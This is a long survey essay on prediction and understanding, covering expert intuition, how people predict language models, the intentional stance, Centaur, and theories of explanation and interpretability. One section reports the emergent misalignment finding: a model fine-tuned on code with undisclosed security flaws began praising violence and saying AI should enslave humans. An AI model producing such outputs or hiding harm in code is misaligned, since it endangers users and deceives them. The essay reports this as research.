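Running the factory may not have required the knowledge that the written questions tested. A manager could succeed by remembering what had worked before, such as employing 700 workers after an output of 5,000 tons. Psychologists call this kind of memory a look-up table. It contains no general rule, so it doesn't help in situations the manager has not met.

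Several of the studies that Dienes and Berry review support this account. In one, people knew more about situations they had met at the factory than about ones the experimenters had made up. When they were shown a situation they had handled correctly before, they repeated their earlier response 57 per cent of the time. In another, people did best in situations where they had already succeeded and were no better than chance in new ones. In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey found that people did better in old situations whether or not they could recognise them, so at least some of this memory may be unconscious.

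Buchner and colleagues used the look-up table to explain why good managers might answer fewer questions correctly. A good manager keeps the output near the target and so rarely sees what happens elsewhere, while a bad manager sees much more of the factory. The researchers tested this on 38 students, who each had two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who hit the target more often had seen fewer different situations (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had seen more situations answered more questions correctly (0.37). But the correlation between control and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. Among 28 of the students it was −0.73, but a statistical procedure had selected them using those same two scores, so the figure deserves less weight.

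A second experiment showed that wider experience doesn't always help. Buchner and colleagues gave some students a new target in each block so that they would see more of the factory. They did, but they answered about 8 of 24 questions correctly, while students with a constant target answered almost 10. Buchner and colleagues suggest that the students with changing targets had met too many situations to remember any of them well.

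The control scores also need careful interpretation, because a manager could do as well as a typical student without looking at the display. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 managers who employed 900 workers on every turn. On average, these managers hit the target about 10 times in 30 turns. The students in the first experiment averaged 7.6 hits in the first block and about 9 in the second.

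Taatgen and Wallach argue in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based* that how people learn depends on the task, and that memory for cases dominates in the factory task because its rule is so hard to find. Dienes and Berry describe another task, in which people tried to make a simulated person friendlier. In one version, the person's friendliness was the user's latest input plus a constant, with a little random variation. People who practised this version could respond correctly in new situations. In another version, the simulated person responded to the user's previous input instead of the latest one, and people who practised it could respond correctly only in situations they had already met.

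The original claim about two competing kinds of learning is therefore in some doubt. It is much clearer that people can get better at controlling a system without being able to explain it, and that what they learn may apply only to situations they have met.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

An experienced nurse sometimes senses that a premature baby has an infection before blood tests show it, while an experienced stock picker may be just as sure of his choices and do no better than chance. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked what explains this difference. They approached the question from opposite sides, since Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgement and Klein for studying the skill of people such as firefighters.

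They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is poor evidence that these conditions are met, because people can feel just as sure without them.

A language model partly meets the condition of regularity. Its behavior is fairly stable while its weights stay the same, although individual answers vary because words are chosen partly at random. Its provider can also change the instructions that come before every conversation without telling users. Familiar signs of knowledge may also mislead users. A person who answers fluently and in detail often knows the subject, but a language model can write fluently about things it gets wrong.

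The quality of the feedback depends on the task and on which answers the user checks. A programmer who asks for a short piece of code finds out within seconds whether it runs. Someone who asks for a summary of a long document and reads only the summary may never find out whether it was right. A user who checks only the answers that look odd will never discover the errors that look normal, and so will overestimate how well she can spot mistakes.

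Kahneman and Klein mention a more extreme case of misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century physician seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

Long practice is the hardest condition to meet, because developers replace their leading models every few months. Someone who has used the same assistant for two years may have used half a dozen models. Much of what she has learned will still apply, since successive models often have similar training, but she can't tell in advance which parts will.

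The experiments with the simulated person show how prediction from experience can fail. Once people had learned to control it, the researchers reversed the relationship, so that its friendliness went from about two steps below the input to about two steps above. According to Dienes and Berry, this disrupted people who had practised the version with a delay, but not those who had practised the simpler one. People who remember only cases have to learn new ones when something changes, because they have no rule to correct.

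Intuition about a language model is therefore most trustworthy for a task that someone does often, with the same model, and where mistakes soon become obvious. Intuition about how the model would handle a quite different task is based on much less experience.

### How well people predict language models

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge a model's abilities from one of its answers. They asked each person how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed the person the model's answer to another question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral reasoning.

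For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change what people expected of the other. When people did change their minds, they did so fairly consistently, and BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict when. It also predicted that people would change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent of the time) than after a right one (32 per cent).

People often made inferences that would have been reasonable about a human but were wrong about a language model. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match. People then thought it more likely to answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

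To compare models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each of eight models, and scored each belief as follows:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the estimated belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The overall score is the average of these scores divided by the highest possible average. An α of 1 suits someone who uses a model whenever she thinks it more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure.

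GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50 per cent threshold (0.569) but the lowest at the 99 per cent threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do worse where mistakes are serious, because people become overconfident about it. But the highest score at the 99 per cent threshold, from a much weaker model called Alpaca, was only 0.392, and all these scores depend on BERT's estimates and on 500 sampled pairs of questions.

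The scores are better evidence that people would have been overconfident about all eight models. At the 99 per cent threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people would have given the model roughly a 60 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly.

These results are dated, since newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. The people surveyed also saw only one answer, from a model whose name they didn't know, so the study measures how people extrapolate from very little evidence. A user with a year's experience might do better.

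Researchers have far more experience, but they also find results hard to predict. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed specialists in language processing pairs of research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which had done better in tests. The specialists were right 48.9 per cent of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. A language model the team had trained on earlier results was right 64.4 per cent of the time.

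Neuroscientists did somewhat better in a study by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, published online in late 2024. The neuroscientists read two versions of a paper's summary, one with an altered result, and picked the real one 63 per cent of the time. Language models averaged 81 per cent. Both tasks are hard, because nobody would have run most of these experiments if the results had been obvious. The low scores don't mean the specialists are bad at predicting how systems behave in everyday use.

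### A surprise called emergent misalignment

Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported giving GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained only code, yet when the researchers asked the new model unrelated questions, it sometimes praised violence, gave dangerous advice or wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Few people seem to have expected this result, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security.

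*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up paper from the same year by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, mentions a survey, conducted before the result was published, in which experts found it "highly unexpected". The survey is better evidence of what experts expected than their memories would be, since many would probably say afterwards that they had seen it coming. But it can't be used to estimate how often experts are wrong, because it covers a single result, which the researchers probably chose because it had surprised them.

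In the experts' extensive experience, extra training on a narrow task mostly changed how a model did that task. They had no comparable experience of training a model on concealed harm.

### Predicting a system by its beliefs and goals

People can sometimes predict what a system will do in a new situation without a look-up table or knowledge of its mechanism. For example, someone playing chess against a computer expects it to take an undefended queen, even if she has never seen the position and knows nothing about the program, because she assumes that it "wants" to win and "knows" where the pieces are.

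The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and described it most fully in his 1987 book of that name. Someone taking this stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what goals it ought to have, given its purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those goals if those beliefs were true.

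Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting a system. In the physical stance, one works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one works from what the system is designed to do, and so can predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time without opening the clock. The intentional stance requires the least knowledge of the system, but it works only while the system behaves rationally. A faulty chess program may leave its own queen undefended, and predicting when this will happen requires going back to the program's design.

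Dennett thought any system we can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance really has beliefs. Many philosophers disagree. Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. We could predict it as though it were rational, but it would only be looking up replies. We can use the intentional stance without settling this dispute, as long as its predictions are right.

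### Do language models act as if they had beliefs?

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, representing how strongly a model believes something, could predict its answers to many different questions. Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

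For each kind of problem there were 500 cases, and Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 separate questions about every case. Three of these asked how likely something was, for instance that the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three that ought to have the same answer:

- screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 10 per cent
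- accept or decline a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient

Anyone who wants the best average outcome should say yes to all three if the chance of disease is above 10 per cent, and no to all three if it is below.

Smolin and Wilder then inferred a belief between 0 and 1 for each case from some of the model's answers, and used it to predict the others. They assumed that a stronger belief always makes a model more likely to act. For yes-or-no decisions, their formula amounts to this:

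odds of acting = (odds of belief ÷ odds at the threshold)^β

The threshold is the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β is how sharply it switches between the two. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and β is 2. A model with a belief of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, has odds of acting of (9/4)², or about 5 to 1, so it acts about 83 per cent of the time. With a belief of 5 per cent, it acts about 18 per cent of the time.

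Success was measured by how often the prediction correctly ordered pairs of cases that the model had answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Using two numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference.

Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test of whether the predictions still worked when the wording or the kind of problem changed. They fitted their formula to two of the three wordings, such as the thresholds and the bets, and used it to predict decisions under the third. They did the same with the three kinds of problem, and then changed both the wording and the kind of problem at once. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones.

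Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent wordings, often requiring a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form. This difference was largely absent in the strongest model. For the best models, the probability they gave when asked directly achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict a capable model from its answers, but the test covers only part of what Dennett had in mind. Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's decision about a patient from its other answers about the same patient, not by working out what it ought to believe given the patient's details. An observer who hasn't yet asked the model about the patient therefore can't make the same prediction. The model's goals also came mostly from its instructions. A model that gives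 a figure of 20 per cent and then follows an instruction to act above 10 per cent is consistent, but we learn little from this about what it would do without such instructions.

It is also unclear whether a probability the model states reflects a belief it holds across conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An answer in one conversation is therefore a less reliable guide to what the same model will do in another.

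### Centaur

A computer program can learn from far more cases than a person can, with clear feedback on every one. It may then predict a system very well but be as hard to explain as the system itself.

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, predicts human choices in this way. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Centaur reads an experiment's instructions and what a participant has done so far, then predicts the participant's next choice.

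In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the psychological models designed for those tasks did. It also predicted well when researchers changed a task's story, for example from spaceships to magic carpets, or its structure, and for some kinds of task absent from its training.

Binz and colleagues called Centaur a model of human cognition, and many psychologists objected. *Science* reported tests by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to choose one particular option every time. A model that understood the order would have followed it, but Centaur's predictions still partly matched what people had chosen under the original instructions. This suggests that Centaur had learned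 patterns in the sequences of choices that had little to do with the participants' goals.

Sabrina Namazova and colleagues distinguished predicting a person's next choice from imitating the person. When Centaur predicts someone's twentieth choice, it can use the person's 19 previous choices. When it produces all 20 itself, each unlikely choice affects the ones that follow. They found that Centaur predicted people's choices well, but its behaviour differed systematically from theirs when it acted as a participant.

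These objections count more against the claim that Centaur works like a human mind than against its predictions. A psychologist may find Centaur very useful for predicting how people will choose in a slightly altered version of a familiar experiment. But the digit test shows that she shouldn't assume it will be as accurate in every experiment she can describe to it.

Centaur may also help people find explanations. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which participants chose between two products using experts' ratings. They wrote a simple rule for how people chose, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. They revised the rule to cover these choices, and the new rule predicted about as well as Centaur, but people could still read it. Without Centaur, they couldn't have told which of the rule's failures were worth trying to explain and which were random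 variation in people's choices.

### Rare events and changed conditions

A person or program that predicts from experience can learn only from cases that have occurred. In each block of 30 turns, the students in Buchner and colleagues' study encountered about 20 of the 144 possible combinations of output and workforce. Those who kept closest to the target generally encountered the fewest. If something had pushed the factory far from its usual output, these students might have known the least about how to bring it back. Similarly, a user who gives a language model only the tasks it does well may know little about how it handles others.

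Experience with one system may not carry over to another, even when both follow the same rule. In a study that Dienes and Berry describe, people learned to control either a simulated person or a simulated transport system, and both followed the same equation. Practice with one simulated person helped with another, and practice with buses helped with trains, but practice with people did not help with transport. Telling participants how two similar tasks were connected reduced the benefit.

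Rare events are hard to predict from experience even if nothing changes. Someone who has had a thousand conversations with a model has probably never seen a failure that occurs once in ten thousand, although a model with millions of users may produce it every day. She has had no practice recognising the signs that come before it, and each conversation that went well may have made her more confident.

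People can make up for some of this by deliberately creating unusual conditions, as Betley and colleagues did when they trained a model on insecure code. But there are far more possible changes than anyone can try, and experience of a system in its normal state gives little indication of which ones will matter.

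## Is reliable prediction already understanding?

Centaur predicts people's choices very well, but few psychologists would say that it explains them. According to one of the best-known theories of explanation, from the 1940s, this gap should be easy to close, because an explanation and a scientific prediction are the same argument and differ only in whether someone gives it before or after the event.

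### One argument, before or after

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) begins with a thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. Some statements in this explanation describe the conditions, such as the hot water and the glass tube partly full of mercury. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim also required that the laws be necessary for the derivation and that the statements be testable and true.

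Deriving the mercury's drop from laws and conditions is an explanation if we have already seen the drop, and a prediction if we derive it beforehand. Philosophers later called this the symmetry thesis. It implies that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every prediction of this form could serve as an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that many everyday explanations therefore fall short. For example, people say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

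### The counterexamples

A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but Douglas points out in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that it is a very poor explanation of the storm. A drop in air pressure lowers the barometer and comes before the storm. Hempel and Oppenheim could have replied that no real law connects barometers with storms, since a broken barometer can fall in fine weather.

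The flagpole example is harder to answer. If the sun is at an angle a above the horizon, then

height of pole = length of shadow × tan a

A pole with a 12-metre shadow when the sun is at 40 degrees must be about 10 metres high. This follows from the law that light travels in straight lines. The same equation gives the shadow's length from the pole's height, but only this second calculation is an explanation. The shadow is 12 metres long because of the pole's height and the sun's position, while the pole is 10 metres high because somebody made it that high. Both calculations have the same logical form, so something other than logical form must make the second one an explanation.

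Other examples seem to be explanations that could not have been predictions. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that evolutionary biology aims to explain rather than predict. Suppose a flood on an island drowns every animal that can't swim. A biologist can explain afterwards why all the survivors are swimmers, but could not have predicted this without knowing the flood was coming. A defender of symmetry can answer that the flood is one of the conditions, and that anyone who had known about it could have made the prediction.

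That answer doesn't work for another of Scriven's examples, paresis, a disease of the brain that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis. The syphilis seems to explain why a particular patient has it, yet a doctor who knew about the syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not get it. Hempel and Oppenheim could call this explanation incomplete, like the one about the tyre, but they would have to say the same about a great many explanations in medicine.

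Scriven's claim about evolution was probably too strong. Winther (2009), in *Prediction in Selectionist Evolutionary Theory*, argues that the theory can make predictions, citing the evolution of *E. coli* bacteria and the origin of complex cells. Douglas also counts a claim about the past as a prediction if whoever makes it doesn't yet know whether it is true. By that standard, a biologist who expects mitochondrial DNA to resemble bacterial DNA because she thinks mitochondria descend from bacteria is making a prediction. However, Cleland reports in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science* that scientists often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful predictions, and that the predictions they do make are usually too vague to be decisive.

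By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis. Douglas thinks they were right, but that they then neglected prediction altogether. When Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he left out a paragraph saying that explanations matter because they help us anticipate and control events. Douglas wants to recover that idea without reviving the symmetry thesis. She thinks we should judge a scientific explanation by whether it helps people make new, testable predictions.

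### What a person who understands can do

An explanation can exist without anybody understanding it, so several philosophers have asked what else understanding requires. Michael Strevens argues in "No Understanding without Explanation" (2013) that a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. Reciting the explanation is not enough, and neither is predicting the phenomenon successfully, however long the success continues. On his account, the commuter does not understand the traffic jam she predicts.

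Alison Hills set out in 2016 what such a grasp might consist of. As Beisbart summarises her account in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), someone who understands why a thing happened has a correct belief about what explains it, along with six abilities. She can:

- follow another person's explanation
- explain it in her own words
- infer the outcome from the facts that explain it
- infer what would happen if those facts were slightly different
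- give the right explanation when told the outcome
- give the right explanation for a slightly different outcome

Someone who understands the jam on the ring road can infer from the density of cars and the drivers' delayed responses that 22 cars are likely to jam. She can also infer that 10 cars probably won't, and explain why. The commuter can predict her own jam, but from the time and the weather rather than the facts that explain it.

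Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) imagined an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly but gives no hint of how. They argued that it would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how a theory's predictions come about. They proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation, a test quoted in Chirimuuta's *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020). For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Whether a theory passes the test depends partly on the scientists' skills and background knowledge. On de Regt and Dieks' account, scientists understand a phenomenon only when an intelligible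 theory yields an explanation that also fits the evidence.

De Regt and Dieks wrote that scientists should "develop a feeling for the consequences" of a theory, which is a kind of trained intuition. A physicist acquires it by solving many problems and finding out which answers were right, which is close to the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for any reliable intuition. So a person needs some predictive intuition about a theory to fully understand what it explains. The commuter's intuition is about her road, while a traffic engineer also has intuition about the theory of how jams form. The engineer can therefore predict, without ever having seen it tried, that a driver who holds a steady speed will damp the waves.

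A feeling for a theory's consequences is also different from the satisfying feeling of having understood. The philosopher J. D. Trout warned in 2002 that this satisfaction can deceive us, and Beisbart notes that it has accompanied "explanations" that explain very little by present standards. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, quotes Carl Craver's remark that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from "the pleasure of misunderstanding". A scientist can check her feeling for a theory by seeing whether the consequences she expects follow from it, but the satisfaction comes with no expectations to check, and experiments suggest that people often overrate their own understanding. Even a feeling that passes this check isn't enough because, as Thompson says, a person can fully understand a theory that is wrong.

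### Feynman's test

In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) propose a very similar test for neuroscience, which they credit to the physicist Richard Feynman. We understand a physical theory if we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Physicists, for example, can say a good deal about how fluids flow without solving for every flow numerically. If simulating every detail of a brain circuit were the only way to predict an animal's behaviour, Gao and Ganguli would be reluctant to say we understood it.

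By this test, mathematicians understand rule 90 well and rule 30 rather poorly, because rule 90 is the only one of the two whose behavior they can predict without running it.

Gao and Ganguli then apply the test to artificial neural networks. In 2015, researchers had complete access to these networks but still no meaningful understanding of how they worked. Gao and Ganguli did list some general results that people can use without simulating a network, such as how the complexity of what a network can compute grows with its number of layers. But these results apply to whole classes of networks and are little help in predicting what a particular network will do.

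Later work on circuits has produced some understanding of particular networks. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds by combining an estimate of the total with a separately computed last digit. Someone who knows this can predict some of its likely mistakes without running it. If only the estimate were wrong, the last digit should still be right, so the answer would be off by a multiple of 10. Hills requires the ability to draw this sort of conclusion about altered cases for understanding.

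### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Chirimuuta argues that in some parts of neuroscience, scientists can have accurate predictions or intelligible models but not both. Her first case comes from devices that use a person's brain activity to move a cursor or a robotic arm. Such a device needs a decoder, a program that works out the intended movement from the firing of neurons in the motor cortex.

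An early decoder, from 1986, assumed that each neuron fires fastest for one preferred direction of movement. It predicts the intended movement by adding up the directions:

predicted movement = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ

Here r is a neuron's firing rate and d is an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at 30 and one that prefers "left" fires at 10, the predicted movement is about 18 degrees to the left of straight down. Anyone can see without calculating that if the "left" neuron fired faster, the arrow would swing further left. But the decoder assumed that the preferred directions are evenly spread across the neurons, which is false, and that firing rates follow a simple curve, which isn't quite true.

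Later decoders added statistical smoothing to handle noisy recordings. Then David Sussillo and colleagues trained a recurrent network, one with feedback loops, to link neural activity to movement without assuming what the neurons represent. Users reached their targets faster with it than with the older type of decoder, and it was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses. But its builders could not describe, even roughly, how the neurons' firing related to the speed of movement.

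The same thing happened in research on vision. Simple models that add up the light falling on different parts of a neuron's field of view predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well, but not to natural scenes. Networks did much better. One trained only on responses to flickering noise, like the snow on an untuned television, also predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

Chirimuuta gives four reasons why the older models were intelligible: scientists could draw them as simple circuits, their builders stated assumptions about what the neurons were doing, their outputs were roughly proportional to their inputs, and their builders knew the function relating the two. The networks predict better because they capture a complicated function, which also makes them hard to understand. Chirimuuta doesn't expect better tools for inspecting networks to remove the problem. Even if researchers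 could write out a network's equations, there would be too many terms for anyone to see how changing one would affect the result. She expects this trade-off between prediction and understanding wherever the system is complicated and researchers need predictions outside controlled experiments, though she doesn't claim that it occurs throughout science.

If she is right, people can gain understanding from models that are partly false, which conflicts with Strevens's demand for a correct explanation. Chirimuuta accepts this, and thinks a model has to simplify and distort the brain before people can understand it. This is convincing when the distortion is harmless, as when a physicist ignores air resistance on a falling stone, but less so when nobody knows how much the distortion matters. A student who has mastered the 1986 decoder understands the decoder, but how well the student understands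 the motor cortex depends on how much of the decoder is true of it.

### Understanding the model and understanding the brain

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, think Chirimuuta confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand the brain. They agree that complex models are harder to understand, but argue that someone who partly understands an accurate model may know more about the brain than someone who completely understands a poor one.

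In their example, five factors determine some behaviour. Bob's model adds up two of them, which he can do perfectly in his head. Alice's model includes all five with different weights, but she makes slips and always leaves out the fifth. To put numbers on this, suppose the true value is

0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅

and every factor is 10. The true value is 27. Bob gets 20, and Alice, if she makes no slips, gets 26. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the behaviour better.

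The example shows that someone can have one of the two kinds of understanding without the other, but it is a weak guide to neural networks. Alice wins because she predicts better, and Crook and Kästner count rough prediction as one part of understanding, along with answering a wide range of questions and being able to intervene. The example doesn't test those other two abilities. Alice also has a formula she can read, which the user of a trained network lacks. Crook and Kästner recognise this difficulty and rely on methods for interpreting networks to overcome it. They say that whether complex models deepen understanding is an empirical question.

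One of their cases suggests that networks can help even when nobody has traced all their workings. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory during a delay. Some of the networks had connections that changed strength for a short time after use, which some neuroscientists believe is important for human working memory. Both kinds of network coped with distractions. When the researchers removed connections, the networks with changing connections lost their abilities more gradually, and their activity was also more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. The researchers found this support for the memory hypothesis by comparing networks that differed in a known way, without decoding their weights.

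The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Chirimuuta is right about the individual decoders, and Crook and Kästner are right that neuroscientists can learn about the brain from networks they don't fully understand. But Crook and Kästner's answer works only when the network is a tool for studying something else. If someone wants to understand a language model, the model is itself the phenomenon, so any gap in their understanding of the model is a gap in their understanding of the phenomenon.

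### What a network would have to give us

In 2022 the philosopher Emily Sullivan instead attributed the problem to what she called link uncertainty, a lack of evidence for the connection between a model and the thing it models. On her view, scientists can learn about the world from an opaque network if they have good evidence for that connection. For example, a biologist would learn nothing about how fish look from the network that detects fingers instead of fish, however accurate its answers.

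Beisbart agrees that the link matters but thinks explanation requires more. He asks what a scientist needs in order to understand why a storm occurred, if she knows only how to train a network and has used it to predict the storm. Some of the networks he has in mind forecast the weather across the whole globe almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their makers used almost no meteorology to build them. The network's prediction amounts to an argument:

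1. At the start, temperature, pressure and so on have certain values.
2. The later values depend on these in the way the network calculates.
3. So the later values will be such and such.

This has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim described, but with the network's calculation in place of the laws they required. That calculation might reflect laws or causes, or only correlations that happen to hold, and the scientist can't tell which. She can tell with a conventional weather simulation, because its programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it. Such a simulation may contain a known explanation even if it is too complicated for anyone to follow.

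Beisbart draws his conditions for understanding from several accounts of it. They require an explanation, such as one that includes a law, a cause or a mechanism, and it must be correct, at least in important respects. The scientist must accept it, have good reasons for accepting it, and be able to use it to draw conclusions. A network gives her understanding if it contains such an explanation and she meets the other conditions. He thinks this is possible but rare.

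An apparent success shows how demanding the conditions are. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the movements of the planets and then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and they had included two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out". The result was still an achievement, because they had not supplied the law of gravitation itself, but it doesn't show that researchers could extract an explanation from a network built without such knowledge.

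Beisbart also considers a scientist who has run a network so often that she can roughly anticipate its predictions. She passes something like de Regt and Dieks' test, and Beisbart grants that she may have some understanding of the subject, in the sense that she grasps how some of its aspects are connected. He denies that she understands why any particular storm occurs, because she has no explanation to draw her conclusions from. By the same reasoning, someone who has used a language model every day for a year, or who predicts it by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, may have some understanding of it without being able to explain its answers. This seems fairer than saying that such a person understands the model completely or not at all.

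### Predictions that survive interventions

Perhaps a causal explanation is simply a prediction that remains correct when someone intervenes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but no storm follows if someone forces the needle down. Shining a lamp on part of the flagpole's shadow shortens the shadow without changing the pole's height, whereas sawing a metre off the pole does shorten the shadow. James Woodward developed a similar account in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, in which an explanation has to show what would have happened if things had been different.

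The proposal deals well with a case that Douglas takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Air force pilots who were praised for a very good flight nearly always did worse next time, and those who were criticized for a very bad one did better. An instructor could predict this from experience and be right almost every time. He would probably conclude that criticism works and praise does harm. But an exceptionally good or bad flight is partly luck, so the next one is likely to be more ordinary whatever anybody says. The instructor would therefore be wrong to predict that the pattern would change if he stopped commenting.

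It also deals with paresis. Treating the syphilis in time would have prevented paresis, so the syphilis helps to explain it, even though most patients with untreated syphilis never develop it.

Applying the test to a network takes care, because changing a network's input is different from intervening in the world. Suppose a network has learned to forecast storms from barometer readings. If a researcher enters a lower reading, the network will forecast a storm because storms usually go with low readings, even though pushing the barometer's needle down would not cause a storm. Beisbart makes a similar point about a study of global warming that used another kind of learned model. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger ran the model with and without the human influence on the climate, and it reproduced the observed warming only with that influence included. This is some evidence that human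 activity is a cause. But the inference is safe only if no other cause changes along with the one the researchers removed, which they need prior knowledge of the climate to establish. Even then, they would have identified one cause without learning how it produces the warming.

A harder problem is that predictions can stay accurate under intervention and still explain nothing to the person who makes them. The managers of the simulated sugar factory intervened on every turn, and many learned what would follow without being able to explain why. Hills's requirement helps here, because what they learned generally didn't work in new situations. But a network with enough data might predict correctly even in new situations. Chirimuuta notes that the networks in her cases can predict how a neuron would respond to stimuli they have never processed, so they can be used to answer at least some of Woodward's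 questions. These predictions still don't explain to a neuroscientist why the neuron responds that way rather than another. She leaves open whether the networks would count as explanations on Woodward's account, because he may also require an explanation to state how one thing depends on another.

Some explanations also don't involve interventions. If someone photographs a handful of tossed sticks in mid-air, more of them will be close to horizontal than to vertical. Lipton's explanation is that a stick can point in many horizontal directions but along only one vertical line, a geometric fact that nobody can change to see what happens.

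The proposal therefore works better as a test of whether someone has found a causal explanation than as a definition of understanding. Scientists could work out many causes by questioning an oracle that correctly predicted the result of every intervention, but De Regt and Dieks would still say that a scientist who only repeated its answers did not understand them. The researchers who changed the last digit of Haiku's sum had more than an oracle's answer, because they could say which step in the calculation would change that digit.

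## Do findings about a network's insides predict what it does on new inputs?

Researchers usually test an account of a network's insides on the same kind of input they used to find it, but people who depend on the network often worry about how it will behave on new kinds of input. *Position* (2026), a position paper on the science of AI, argues that explanations tested only on familiar inputs can create an illusion of understanding, and that a good explanation should predict when a model will succeed or fail on new inputs. It adds that sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features, can produce plausible features even in an untrained network with random weights.

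### Counting or nesting

It is easier to test such predictions when the experimenter knows in advance what a network might have learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training examples. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule adds that, reading from the left, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets in the first j places of a string of length n, then

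counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

| String | Opening minus closing, after each bracket | Counting | Nesting | Kind used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | True | True | Yes |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | Yes |
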